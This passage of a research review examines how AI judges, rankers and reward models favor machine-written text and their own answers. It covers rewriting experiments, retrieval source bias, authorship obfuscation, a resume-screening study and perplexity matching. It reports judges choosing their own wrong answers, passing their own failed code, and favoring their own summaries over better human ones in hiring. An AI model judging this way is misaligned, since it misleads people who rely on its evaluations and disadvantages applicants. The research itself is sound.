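The effect of starting with a vowel is the score with the vowel minus the score without it. Comparing originals with rewrites gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 for the first review and −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0 for the second, an average of −1.0, which would suggest that the reward model dislikes vowels. Comparing rewrites with rewrites of rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 and −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1, an average of −0.05. Across the whole set of reviews, the single-rewrite estimate got worse as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

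Several real reward models also looked strongly biased toward length in a plain comparison of long and short responses, but double rewriting shrank that effect considerably. The method is also cheap, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

Double rewriting increases the number of versions in a test of AI favoritism from four to six. The scores below are invented. In this example, a judge gives 1.0 point for error-free text, 0.5 for model style and 0.3 for ideas the model chose, and only the human original contains errors.

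| Version | Source by a person | Source by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Rewritten into the other style | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| Rewritten back into its own style | 7.0 | 7.8 |

The originals differ by 1.8 points. With a single rewrite, the estimated effect of model style is 7.5 − 6.0 = 1.5 on the human source and 7.8 − 7.3 = 0.5 on the model source, so an experimenter might report that style matters three times as much when a person supplied the ideas. That interaction is false because it comes entirely from errors corrected in the rewrite. Comparing rewrites only with rewrites gives a style effect of 0.5 for both sources. The effect of the model's ideas is the difference between rewrites in the same style, which is 7.8 − 7.5 = 0.3 in model style and 7.3 − 7.0 = 0.3 in human style.

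The second rewrite also serves as a manipulation check. If rewriting changed only the style, a human text rewritten into model style and back should score the same as the original. Here it scores 7.0 instead of 6.0, so the rewriter's side effects add one point.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method works under two assumptions, which they describe as sufficient but not necessary. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and the judge's response to them must simply add to its response to the attribute. The first assumption is plausible for vowels and sentiment but much less so for style, because a model asked to write like a person may add typos or clumsy phrasing on purpose. The side effects then differ by direction and no longer cancel.

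A harder problem is that the marks of rewriting, such as clean copy, are partly what an experiment on AI favoritism is meant to measure. Double rewriting subtracts any change the rewriter makes in both directions as noise, even if the judge favors text for that very change. In the example, a person who runs a draft through a model gains 1.5 points, which is the relevant figure for what people lose by not using AI. The 0.5 is the better estimate of how much the judge rewards the part of the style that a rewriter can add or remove. An experiment that has produced all six versions can report both.

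### Rewriting into human style

Rewriting model style into human style is the weak half of the design. *Small Is Enough* (2026) tested models trained to restore AI-edited paragraphs to one person's own style. Several model judges, but no people, then rated how AI-like each text seemed, from 0 to 10. Human paragraphs averaged 3.47, the AI-edited versions 6.85 and the restored versions 5.34, so the rewriting reversed a little under half of the increase. The averages are a rough guide because the judges disagreed a lot. ChatGPT gave human paragraphs 1.50 on average, while Mistral placed every kind of text between 6 and 8.

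A rewriter can also change a text's style a lot in the wrong direction. *Please Make it Sound like Human*, a 2026 study of AI-to-human rewriting, tracked 11 features of style and found that BART-large's rewrites were much closer to human writing than those of Mistral 7B, a far bigger model. The size of the change was a poor guide to how close a rewrite came to human writing, and the study argues that the usual summary scores don't distinguish between the two.

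Suppose that, in the six versions, the rewriter removes only half of the model style. The model text in "human" style then scores 7.55 instead of 7.3, and the human text rewritten twice scores 7.25 instead of 7.0. The measured style effect falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in both columns, though the judge hasn't changed. A small measured effect is therefore weak evidence that style has little influence on the judge, unless the experimenter has also shown that the rewrites pass for human. The paraphrases in *IdeaLens* would fail that test, because a detector classified most of them as AI even when a person had written the source.

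### Rewritten passages in search engines

The best-known rewriting experiments use only the top row of the table. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) studied how search engines rank human passages alongside model rewrites of the same passages. The judges are rankers, which score each passage for relevance and don't generate text.

The texts came from two collections that predate the spread of chatbots, SciFact (5,183 scientific abstracts) and NQ320K (109,739 Wikipedia passages). Llama 2 rewrote each text, given the instruction "Please rewrite the following text" and no information about the search queries. ChatGPT rewrote only the SciFact abstracts, because of the cost.

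The checks were fairly thorough for the time. Most rewrites scored above 0.95 against their originals on a common measure of similarity in meaning. Three or more annotators, who were the researchers and their colleagues, compared 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which text was which. They found the two versions equally relevant to the query in all 50 SciFact pairs and 49 of the 50 NQ320K pairs. The majority also judged the two versions equal in quality in 43 SciFact pairs and 45 NQ320K pairs, with the rest split almost evenly. However, all three annotators agreed on only 20 of the 43, so agreement on quality was weaker than the totals suggest.

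Dai and colleagues then mixed the two versions and used each ranker to order the whole collection. The scores below are roughly the percentage of SciFact queries on which a relevant passage of each kind came first, using Llama 2's rewrites. The last column is the difference between the two scores divided by their average, so a negative number means the ranker favored the rewrites.

| Ranker | How it works | Human passages | Rewritten passages | Relative difference (%) |
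|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Matches words | 26.7 | 21.0 | +23.9 |
| Contriever | Neural | 24.0 | 31.0 | −25.5 |
| TAS-B | Neural | 20.0 | 31.7 | −45.3 |
| ANCE | Neural | 15.3 | 24.7 | −47.0 |
| monoT5 | Neural, reorders BM25's results | 19.7 | 39.7 | −67.3 |

All the neural rankers favored the AI rewrites, an effect Dai and colleagues named source bias. The word-matching rankers mostly favored the human passages, perhaps because people also wrote the queries. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that the preferences of this older kind of ranker vary.

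Another check found that each ranker scored about as well on a collection of only rewrites as on one of only human passages. ANCE found the right passage first for 50.6 percent of the NQ320K queries among human passages and 49.3 percent among rewrites, yet in the mixed collection the rewrites beat the originals by 29.1 to 22.2. The close scores in the separate collections are good evidence that the rewrites kept the information that links a passage to its query, but they can't reveal an advantage shared by all rewrites. If rewriting raised every passage's score by the same amount, the order within a collection of rewrites would stay the same, and the rewrites would still rank above their originals in a mixed collection.

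So the experiment rules out topic and information as explanations but leaves open what the rewriter added. Every model passage was also a rewritten passage, and nobody rewrote the human passages by hand or produced a second rewrite to compare with the first. Llama 2's versions of the NQ320K passages were also about 13 percent shorter than the originals.

Two later studies trace the preference to the rankers' training. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) reproduced the bias on the same passages and noticed that all four neural rankers in the main comparison had been trained on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries paired with passages marked as relevant. Contriever preferred human passages by 19.9 and 17.7 percent on the two collections before that training, and preferred the rewrites by 25.5 and 22.6 percent after it.

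They describe the effect of training on MS MARCO as consistent, which is a little too strong. After the training, seven of the eight combinations of ranker and collection favored the rewrites. But in three of the eight, the ranker had favored model text even more before the training, so the training moved it toward human text.

Their most informative test rewrites the training data. They trained the same rankers once on human passages and once on Llama 2's rewrites of those passages, which kept the content but changed the style. All eight combinations leaned further toward model text after training on the rewrites. On NQ320K, Contriever had a 96.4 percent preference for human passages when trained on human text and a 49.7 percent preference for rewrites when trained on rewrites. The style of the training passages seems to be the only plausible cause of such a large change.

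Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 rankers on 14 collections of human passages and their LLM-written counterparts. The five rankers trained mainly on relevance labels favored the LLM text in all 70 combinations of ranker and collection, significantly so in 61. Three rankers trained without such labels favored human text in 26 of 42 combinations. After Huang and colleagues trained those three on MS MARCO, they favored LLM text in 38 of the 42. The LLM passages tended to be shorter, but the rankers trained on relevance labels still preferred them when Huang and colleagues lengthened them.

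Their explanation is that the passages marked as relevant in MS MARCO already resemble model prose. These passages are more fluent than the rest of the collection and use slightly more specific words, so a ranker that learns to reward those features will also reward a model's rewrite. Dai and colleagues, and later *Perplexity Trap* (2025), had instead proposed that rankers built on language models favor text with low perplexity, meaning wording that such models can easily predict.

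Balog and colleagues come closest to a refutation. They sampled 4,000 query-passage pairs, had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages with Dai and colleagues' prompt, and asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge the relevance of every version on a four-point scale. The rewrites did not get higher grades than the originals. If anything, they got slightly more low grades. Replacing the originals with rewrites in a ranking based on human relevance labels changed the judge's score for that ranking from 0.883 to 0.868 on one set of queries and from 0.818 to 0.825 on the other, and neither change was significant.

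Differences in experimental design probably explain part of the disagreement. Gemini graded each passage alone on a four-point scale, so a slight preference for model prose would seldom change a grade. In a mixed ranking, the original and the rewrite appear in the same list, so even a tiny advantage decides which ranks higher. But design doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because Balog and colleagues also scored the passages with RankT5, a neural ranker that gives fine-grained scores. RankT5 was trained on relevance labels, the kind of training that the two 2026 studies identify as a cause of source bias. Yet rewriting barely changed its scores, and the few changes were increases about as often as decreases. Source bias may therefore depend on the rewriter as well as the ranker.

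Balog and colleagues call their study preliminary. Its main gap is that they assumed, without checking, that rewriting had kept each passage's relevance. They relied on Dai and colleagues' annotators, who had found that it did, but those annotators had read rewrites by Llama 2, while Balog and colleagues used Gemini.

### Disguising the judge's own answer

Rewriting can also test self-preference. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng suggested that judges favor their own answers partly because they can recognize them. If so, disguising the judge's answer should weaken the preference. Mahbub and Feng (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*.

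Mahbub and Feng used the 2,086 validation questions of QuALITY, a reading test with a passage of about 4,200 words and four possible answers for each question. Five models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3) each chose an option and gave a short reason. The same five then judged pairs of these answers, given the passage and question. Mahbub and Feng showed every pair in both orders and dropped the verdicts that changed with the order. They also dropped pairs in which both answers were right or both wrong.

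The remaining questions have a known winner, and harmful self-preference can appear only on those that the judge's own answer lost. The larger models were better judges overall but did badly on these questions. DeepSeek-V3 also overrated itself in general, choosing its own answer 73 percent of the time, although that answer was better 66 percent of the time.

In a separate prompt, Mahbub and Feng asked each judge which of the two answers it had written. On questions where its own answer was wrong, a judge that claimed that answer was also more likely to prefer it (correlation 0.63). The same model made both judgments from the same two texts, so the correlation alone doesn't show that recognition causes the preference.

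Llama 3.3 70B, which was not one of the judges, picked only two words in the judge's reason and replaced them with synonyms. It could not pick words that appeared in the question. The judges then recognized their own answers less often, with a larger drop for the stronger models, and chose the correct rival answer more often. Four additional judges responded the same way.

| Judge | Chose the right answer when its own was wrong (%): before | After | Recognized its own answers (%): before | After |
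|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.78 | 33.52 | 8.28 | 7.11 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.84 | 32.18 | 66.99 | 65.89 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.28 | 31.43 | 76.23 | 72.94 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.56 | 63.94 | 46.17 | 42.84 |

These improvements are modest. Kimi K2 still chose its own wrong answer about two times in three. The gains in accuracy also didn't closely match the drops in recognition, since Mistral had the largest gain and nearly the smallest drop.

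A clumsy synonym could make an answer worse, and a fair judge would then prefer it less. To control for this, Mahbub and Feng gave the same pairs, with and without the synonyms, to judges that had written neither answer. These judges should also have turned against the altered text if the synonyms had made it worse. Every judge's preferences shifted far more when the altered answer was its own. Thirty people hired online also compared the original and altered versions of 500 answers without being told which was which. Five people judged each pair, and their 2,500 verdicts showed no detectable difference in quality.

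These controls deal well with the quality objection, but they don't establish that recognition is what changed. A judge may like its own phrasing, as with the surplus that Roytburg and colleagues measured, and almost any edit makes the answer less like that phrasing. The third-party control can't separate this taste from recognition, because outside judges neither share the taste nor recognize the text as their own.

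The synonyms also weakened some of the judges' correct preferences. Across all questions with one correct answer, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges, with the largest gain, 5.35 points, for Llama 3.1 8B. It fell by 2.80 points for DeepSeek-V3, one of the judges whose self-preference the method was meant to reduce.

Mahbub and Feng repeated the test on programming problems. Another model restyled the judge's faulty code, and they discarded the 2 percent of cases where this changed the output. Accuracy rose or stayed the same against all six rival models, though some of the groups appear to be very small.

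### When the paraphrase made things worse

Mahbub and Feng went further than swapping in two synonyms and tried to remove every difference in style. They had the judge paraphrase its rival's answer so that both answers would read like the judge's own work. The judges got better at picking out their own answers and chose their own wrong answers more often than before, the opposite of what Mahbub and Feng expected.

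They suggest that a judge can tell answers apart by content as well as style. When the style is equalized, the answers still differ in what they claim, and the judge favors the claim it agrees with, an effect they call shared belief. This explanation seems right as far as it goes, but it also exposes a weakness in the recognition test. A model asked which of two identically styled answers it wrote can do well by picking the one it would have given, so a high score may reflect agreement rather than any sensitivity to authorship.

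But the paraphrase has the flaw that double rewriting was designed to remove, since only the rival's answer has been rewritten. The judge is also an unreliable rewriter here, because it may badly restate a correct answer that it had rejected. Mahbub and Feng describe no third-party or human check of these paraphrases. Paraphrasing both answers would treat them alike, and Mahbub and Feng list changes to both answers among the things they did not explore.

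Mahbub and Feng set belief against style by showing the judge its own wrong option with a reason written by the rival, and the rival's correct option with a reason written by the judge. The three stronger models moved toward the correct option when they had written the reason for it, even though it contradicted their original choice. The weaker models held on to their wrong option more firmly when the rival argued for it. Mahbub and Feng conclude that familiar writing has more influence on strong judges and shared belief has more on weak ones.

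A simpler explanation for both results is that judges follow the more convincing argument. Strong models probably write more convincing reasons than their rivals, and weak models less convincing ones, so strong judges would side with their own reasoning and weak judges with their rivals', whatever they believe or recognize. Mahbub and Feng acknowledge that they didn't control for persuasiveness, tone or length. Showing the same crossed pairs to judges that wrote neither reason would help here, as it did with the synonyms. If those judges are swayed just as much, the effect comes from the argument rather than its author.

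## Using texts of mixed human and model authorship

The rewriting experiments start from a text written by either a person or a model, but many real texts are written partly by each. Job applicants have a model polish a resume they wrote, and other people start from a model's draft and change what sounds wrong. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited model drafts toward their own style, and many said they would like to work that way again.

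Sorting texts of mixed authorship into two categories puts a model draft with one corrected typo in the same category as a draft that someone reworked sentence by sentence. The measured preference then depends on where the experimenter sets the boundary between the categories. Research on detecting AI text has the same problem. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) reviews that research and reports that expert editing makes machine text harder to detect, while editing by another model doesn't make it pass as human. One tool in the review therefore uses four categories, adding machine text that was later humanized and human text that a model polished.

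Mixed texts are also useful in experiments because either a person or a model can do the editing. If a judge responds to traces of model writing, its preference for a text should fall as people edit a model's draft and rise as a model polishes a person's draft. A judge that just likes careful revision would favor the edited version in both cases.

### Editing by degrees

The graded design uses the same draft at several levels of editing.

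1. Collect model drafts and, for each one, a human text written for the same task. The human text is the fixed opponent.
2. Have people edit each draft and record every edit separately. Build versions with none, a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the edits, applied in random order. Otherwise the early levels may contain all the big changes.
3. Measure how much of the text each version changed.
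4. Have a blind judge compare every version with the opponent, in both orders.
5. Have people who don't know the authors compare the same pairs.

The experimenter then plots the judge's preference against the share of text changed.

That share has to be measured, because editors and models don't reliably change as much as they are told to. A common measure is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a compression-based measure that tracks editing time better (a correlation of 0.81, against 0.59 to 0.68 for edit distance). But edit distance is the more natural choice for these experiments, because the judge sees only the text and not how long the editing took.

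*Beemo* (2024) provides 2,187 suitable items, each with a human text, a model draft, and versions of that draft edited by experts and by two models. The average edit distance from the draft was 131 for the experts' versions, 141 for GPT-4o's and 171 for Llama 3.1 70B's, compared with 199 for the separate human text. Because the experts and GPT-4o changed the drafts by similar amounts, comparing a judge's responses to their versions could separate the effect of human editing from the effect of editing in general.

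Commissioning human edits is affordable on a small scale. For *Triospect* (2026), five annotators each revised 50 model-written texts, changing more than half of the content by substituting synonyms, altering syntax and reordering sentences. The work cost about $2,000, or $8 a text.

Polishing is easier to vary by degree, because a model does it. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) turned each of 300 human texts into 11 polished versions, four by degree (from "extremely minor" to "major") and seven by the percentage of words to change (from 1 to 75). A similar Arabic dataset, in *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), includes two checks worth copying, a score for whether the meaning survived and another for whether the wording changed as much as requested.

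The check on meaning matters because models sometimes change a text's content when polishing it. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) gives an example of a model that added new information to a review it was asked only to polish. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found large changes in meaning when models edited people's essays.

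### Reading the curve

A smooth decline in preference as people edit more of a model's draft suggests that the judge responds to many small traces, such as habitual word choices, and that each edit removes a few. A sudden drop suggests that the preference depends on one feature, perhaps a stock opening or a list format, or that the draft has to lose a certain amount of its model style before the judge treats it differently. If the preference doesn't change, the judge may be responding to something the editors left alone, such as the choice and order of ideas.

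These interpretations are less certain than they seem. Suppose each quarter of the edits reduces a draft's advantage by the same amount in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the chances of winning and losing).

| Share of edits applied (%) | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage in log-odds | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Draft chosen (%) | 98 | 95 | 88 | 73 | 50 |

The percentages barely move at first and then fall steeply, which looks like a threshold even though every step changed the log-odds by the same amount. Plotting log-odds avoids this. Averaging can hide real sudden drops. If they come at different points in different drafts, after 10 percent of the edits in one and 60 percent in another, the average over a hundred drafts will decline smoothly. The experimenter should therefore look at the curves for individual drafts too.

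### Editing changes the quality as well

Like rewriting, human editing can both improve a text and remove traces of the model, and the judge's curve alone can't separate these effects. In this invented example, people edit a model's draft, and both the judge and blind human raters compare each version with the same human text.

| Text changed (%) | Judge prefers the edited draft (%) | People prefer the edited draft (%) | Gap (points) |
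|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| 25 | 80 | 45 | 35 |
| 50 | 80 | 60 | 20 |

The judge's preference stayed the same as the draft was edited, while people liked the draft more and more, so the judge's excess over the human baseline fell from 50 points to 20. Either the judge responded to neither the improvement nor the loss of AI traces, or it responded to both and the effects canceled out. Edits that change the wording without improving the text would help distinguish these explanations. Without human ratings of every version, the experimenter would see only the judge's flat curve and might conclude that the editing didn't matter.

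Those raters must not know how each text was produced. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 55 percent of the participants who had this information about each research abstract chose the model-edited version over the human and fully model-written ones. Participants without it showed no significant preference. Even without being told, raters may suspect that a model was involved. Most participants in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* guessed which text in a pair was model-assisted, without much certainty, so it makes sense to record the guess along with the rating.

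Differences in quality can also look like favoritism in observational data. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) examined reviews at a machine learning conference, where reviewers who used a model seemed especially lenient toward papers written with a model's help. The study concludes that these reviewers were more lenient in general, and that the pattern appeared because model-aided papers were overrepresented among the weak submissions.

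### Expert edits, one at a time

LAMP, a collection from *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), is the best source of human edits that can be separated from the model's text. Professional writers edited 1,282 model-written paragraphs to remove faults such as clichés and needless exposition, making about eight edits in each. The collection also includes a quality score for each paragraph before and after editing.

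Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, tested how well models agree with experts' writing preferences. On the LAMP test pairs, GPT-4o agreed with the experts 37.8 percent of the time, DeepSeek-R1 39.2 percent and o3 41.4 percent, all below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The judges therefore tended to choose the paragraph that the experts considered worse. Because the test set also includes pairs of two model-written paragraphs, these figures don't measure how often a judge chose a raw draft over its edited version.

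Chakrabarty and colleagues then trained their own judge on the LAMP pairs and built the graded series by undoing all the expert edits in each test paragraph and reapplying them one by one. They scored every intermediate version with the judge, and the median score rose by 0.2 with each edit. But the edited version was always the better one in the judge's training pairs, so a rise was expected. The result does show that researchers can build the intermediate versions and that a judge's scores can reflect single edits.

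No published study seems to have run this series with an off-the-shelf judge, although most of the material already exists. LAMP's quality scores cover only the first and last versions, so the main expense would be collecting human ratings of the versions in between.

### Polishing human papers by degrees

A graded test with a model judge does exist for the other direction, in which a model polishes human drafts. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated peer review with DeepSeek-R1 as the reviewer, which gave model-written papers higher scores than human papers on the same topics, 6.21 against 5.94 on a ten-point scale. On the 15 pairs with the largest gaps, human annotators preferred the human paper 56.7 percent of the time and the model-written paper 33.3 percent.

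To test whether style was responsible, one experiment had a model polish human papers paragraph by paragraph, changing the phrasing but keeping the content. Scores rose significantly with the share of text polished. Papers that averaged 5.69 before polishing averaged 5.94 once 40 percent of the text was polished, a gain that matters when the acceptance threshold is 6.

Before polishing, the polished papers had a lower average than the 5.94 for all the human papers, so they were probably a weaker group. Papers chosen for their low scores tend to do better on a second review even if nobody changes them. This effect could explain a single jump from the originals to the polished versions, but a steady rise with each level of polishing would be hard to explain that way. Reviewing the unpolished papers again would show whether their scores rise without polishing. The human comparisons that Li and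 colleagues describe also don't cover the polished papers, so part of the rise may be a fair reward for clearer writing.

### The hiring experiment

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) used 2,245 resumes that job seekers had written before language models were in wide use. They changed only the executive summary, the short passage in which applicants describe themselves. Nine models each read the rest of the resume and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words, roughly the length range of the middle half of the human summaries. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one and chose the stronger candidate. The two summaries appeared in random order, but each pair appeared only once.

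They define bias as the share of choices that went to the judge's own summary minus the share that went to the human one. A bias of 82 percent means the judge chose its own summary 91 percent of the time. Eight of the nine judges had a bias of 26 to 98 percent before adjustment for quality.

Xu and colleagues adjusted for quality with a regression that estimates how much each measured difference between two summaries affects the choice, and how much preference for the judge's own text remains. The measures include length, tone, pronouns, grammar and similarity to the rest of the resume. The middle column below gives the remaining bias. The last column gives figures calculated with the same formula from the published coefficients for a second version of the experiment, in which the models polished the human summary instead of writing a new one.

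| Judge | Bias with a new summary (%) | Bias with a polished summary (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68 | 54 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67 | 63 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1 | −6 |

These figures come from the June 2026 revision, which gives a range of 67 to 82 percent. Xu and colleagues reported 68 to 92 percent in the extended abstract they published at a 2025 conference on AI ethics.

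In the first version of the experiment, the two summaries differ in content, not only in expression as claimed. In a published example, the applicant's own summary asks for a customer service job and mentions a friendly attitude and skill with network problems. GPT-4o's summary of the same person lists a degree from Ohio State, fluency in English and Twi, and work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. All of that came from the resume, but the judge saw only the summaries, so it would be expected to prefer the one that mentions the degree. The regression can't fully correct for this, because most of its measures describe style and none counts qualifications.

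The polished version controls for content much better, since the prompt forbade adding or removing claims, and the bias was smaller for all nine judges. Part of the original preference may therefore have been for the added facts, although the bias may also have shrunk because polishing keeps more of the person's own wording. Some claims still changed. In one summary, DeepSeek-V3 turned a "proven ability" to build rapport with clients into a "proven track record", and Llama 3.2 1B added business growth, which the applicant had never mentioned.

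Eighteen people hired online also compared summaries without knowing who wrote them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summary even when the raters thought the human one was better. This is the study's most direct evidence of bias, but each of these comparisons relies on three raters, who judged 30 pairs apiece. The raters could also open the full resume, which the AI judges never saw.

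The design also can't establish that the result is self-preference. Each judge compared human summaries only with its own, so it might have preferred any machine summary. Preferences were mixed when judges compared their own summaries with another model's. After the same adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favored its own text by 12 points against GPT-4o and 15.5 against Llama 3.3 70B, while GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own and Llama showed little preference either way. These results fit the shared preference for machine text in Żatuchin's reanalysis.

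### What the bias does to a shortlist

Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting to estimate the practical effect. In each run, a judge picked four of ten summaries, which consisted of a human-written one and one the judge had newly generated for each of five candidates. They ran this 30 times in each of 24 occupations with three judges. Without bias, human summaries would fill two of the four places on average. Instead, applicants who used the judge's model were 23 to 60 percent "more likely" to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting.

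That phrase is ambiguous. The model's summaries took about 2.5 of the four places if 60 percent is a ratio, or 3.5 if it is a difference between selection rates, as the same wording means elsewhere in the study. The simulation also used the new summaries, with their extra facts, and made each candidate compete against a copy of themselves. It shows that a preference found in pairwise comparisons carries over to a longer list, but it doesn't reliably predict how many real applicants would lose an interview.

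The researchers also tried two remedies. In the first, they instructed the judge to focus on the content of the resumes and not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI wrote them. In the second, they took a majority vote of the judge and the two smallest models, which had shown little or no bias.

| Judge | Original bias (%) | With the instruction (%) | With the majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
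| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The vote looks like the better remedy, but most of the improvement could come from added noise. Two voters choosing at random would halve any such bias, taking GPT-4o from 82 to 41. Before adopting the vote, an employer should screen the small models for ability, as Yang and colleagues did with their judges.

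## Matching texts on perplexity

Matching uses existing texts, so it avoids the side effects of rewriting and editing, which are hard to remove. The experimenter picks a property that might explain the judge's preference, finds human and machine texts with the same amount of it, and checks whether the judge still favors the machine texts. The main candidate so far is perplexity, because judges may favor wording they find easy to predict.

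### Computing perplexity

The perplexity of a text is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, or word fragment. For a text of n tokens to which the model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each based on the tokens before it,

> perplexity = exp[ −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n ]

Suppose a model reads "the kettle boiled over" and gives the four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8. The natural logarithms of these are −0.69, −1.39, −2.30 and −0.22, which average −1.15, so the perplexity is exp(1.15), or about 3.2. The model was about as unsure as if it had been choosing among three equally likely words each time. If the last word were "sideways" and the model gave it a probability of 0.008, the perplexity would rise to 10. In a text of 400 tokens, the same swap would raise the perplexity by about 1 percent.

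Because perplexity is an average, a text that is mildly unusual throughout can have the same perplexity as a mostly predictable text with a few very unexpected words. Perplexity also depends on the model used to compute it and on what comes before the text. For example, an answer is usually easier to predict after its question than on its own.

### The familiarity hypothesis

The familiarity hypothesis is that a judge favors text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it. Models write by sampling likely words, so a judge's own outputs should usually be predictable to it. Other models learned from much of the same text, so their outputs should be fairly predictable too, and human writing less so. Favoring predictable text could therefore produce both self-preference and AI favoritism, even in a judge that can't tell who wrote what. If the hypothesis is right, both biases should disappear when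 the two texts have the same perplexity for the judge.

Testing this takes four steps.

1. Choose the model whose perplexity to measure. The hypothesis concerns what the judge finds predictable, so the judge itself is the right choice if its probabilities are available.
2. Compute the perplexity of every text in the context where the judge will read it, for example after the question it answers.
3. Pair each machine text with a human text for the same task that has nearly the same perplexity, or sort all the texts into bins by perplexity. A test of self-preference uses the judge's own texts and other models' texts instead.
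4. Compare the verdicts within each pair or bin, and report how many texts had no match.

Regression adjustment, which Xu and colleagues used to correct for resume quality, has a similar purpose to matching, but it uses all the texts and depends on correctly modeling the shape of the relationship between perplexity and score. In this invented example, the judge's score depends only on perplexity.

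| Author | Logarithm of perplexity | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | 9 |
| Model | 2 | 6 |
| Person | 2 | 6 |
| Person | 3 | 5 |
| Person | 4 | 4 |

The score drops steeply at first and then more slowly. A straight-line regression with a bonus for model authorship gives a drop of 1.4 points per step and a bonus of 0.4. The bonus is false and comes entirely from fitting a straight line to a curve. Matching compares the two texts at 2 and correctly shows no difference. But it discards the other three texts, and it doesn't show how the judge would treat a human text as predictable as the first one.

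### The original finding

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed familiarity as the cause of self-preference. They used 33,000 dialogues from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models, and had eight of the models in the collection act as judges. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. To measure bias, they compared how often the judge agreed with people in two situations:

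> bias = P(judge picks its own answer, when people preferred it) − P(judge picks the other answer, when people preferred that one)

GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 cases where they preferred its answer (94.5 percent), but in only 118 of the 278 cases where they preferred the other answer (42.5 percent). The difference between these rates gives a bias of 0.520, the highest of the eight models. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B also had a clear bias. The other five were close to zero, and three of them slightly undervalued their own answers.

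This metric treats the human verdict as correct, which matters especially when one model usually wins. Suppose GPT-4's answer was better in 95 percent of the pairs and people picked the worse answer 10 percent of the time. People would prefer GPT-4's answer in 86 percent of the pairs, close to the actual 88 percent, but about two thirds of their votes against GPT-4 would be mistakes. A perfect judge would agree with 99 percent of the votes for GPT-4 and only 32 percent of the votes against it, so the metric would give that judge a bias score of 0.67. The 0.520 therefore isn't good evidence of bias unless the human votes were nearly free of error.

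Wataoka and colleagues measured each answer's perplexity, meaning how unpredictable its text was to the judge given the user's question. They sorted the pairs of answers into bins by the difference in perplexity, then compared how often the judge and people picked the first answer in each bin. Five of the six judges in this analysis tended to favor the answer with lower perplexity, and four of them did so more strongly than people did. At the same perplexity difference, those four also picked their own answers about as often as other models' answers. They concluded that the bias comes from perplexity and that authorship matters only because a model's own text is predictable to it.

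The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is limited. Of the four judges, only Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B showed much self-preference. GPT-4, which had the most self-preference, was left out because its perplexities were not available. Llama 2 and Llama 3 judges, added later, also responded to perplexity more than people did, but they couldn't be tested for self-preference because the collection contained none of their own answers.

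Wataoka and colleagues suggest another possible cause, that GPT-4 rewards answers that follow its own policies. In their example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave one, while GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings. People preferred the plain list, and GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Answers that follow GPT-4's policies are probably also predictable to GPT-4, so even with its perplexities it would be hard to tell whether policy or predictability explains the preference.

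### Self-preference at equal perplexity

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested the hypothesis on judges that answer yes or no to specific criteria instead of choosing a winner. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each criterion is a test the code must pass, so the right verdict is known. IFEval has instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. HealthBench pairs medical conversations with criteria written by people, and its reference verdicts came from a majority vote of five models.

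They measured how often a judge wrongly passed an output that had failed a criterion:

> ratio = rate of wrong passes for the judge's own outputs ÷ average rate for outputs from unrelated model families

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38 percent (128 of 337) of the tests that its own code had failed, compared with an average of 1.9 percent for unrelated models, so its ratio was about 20.

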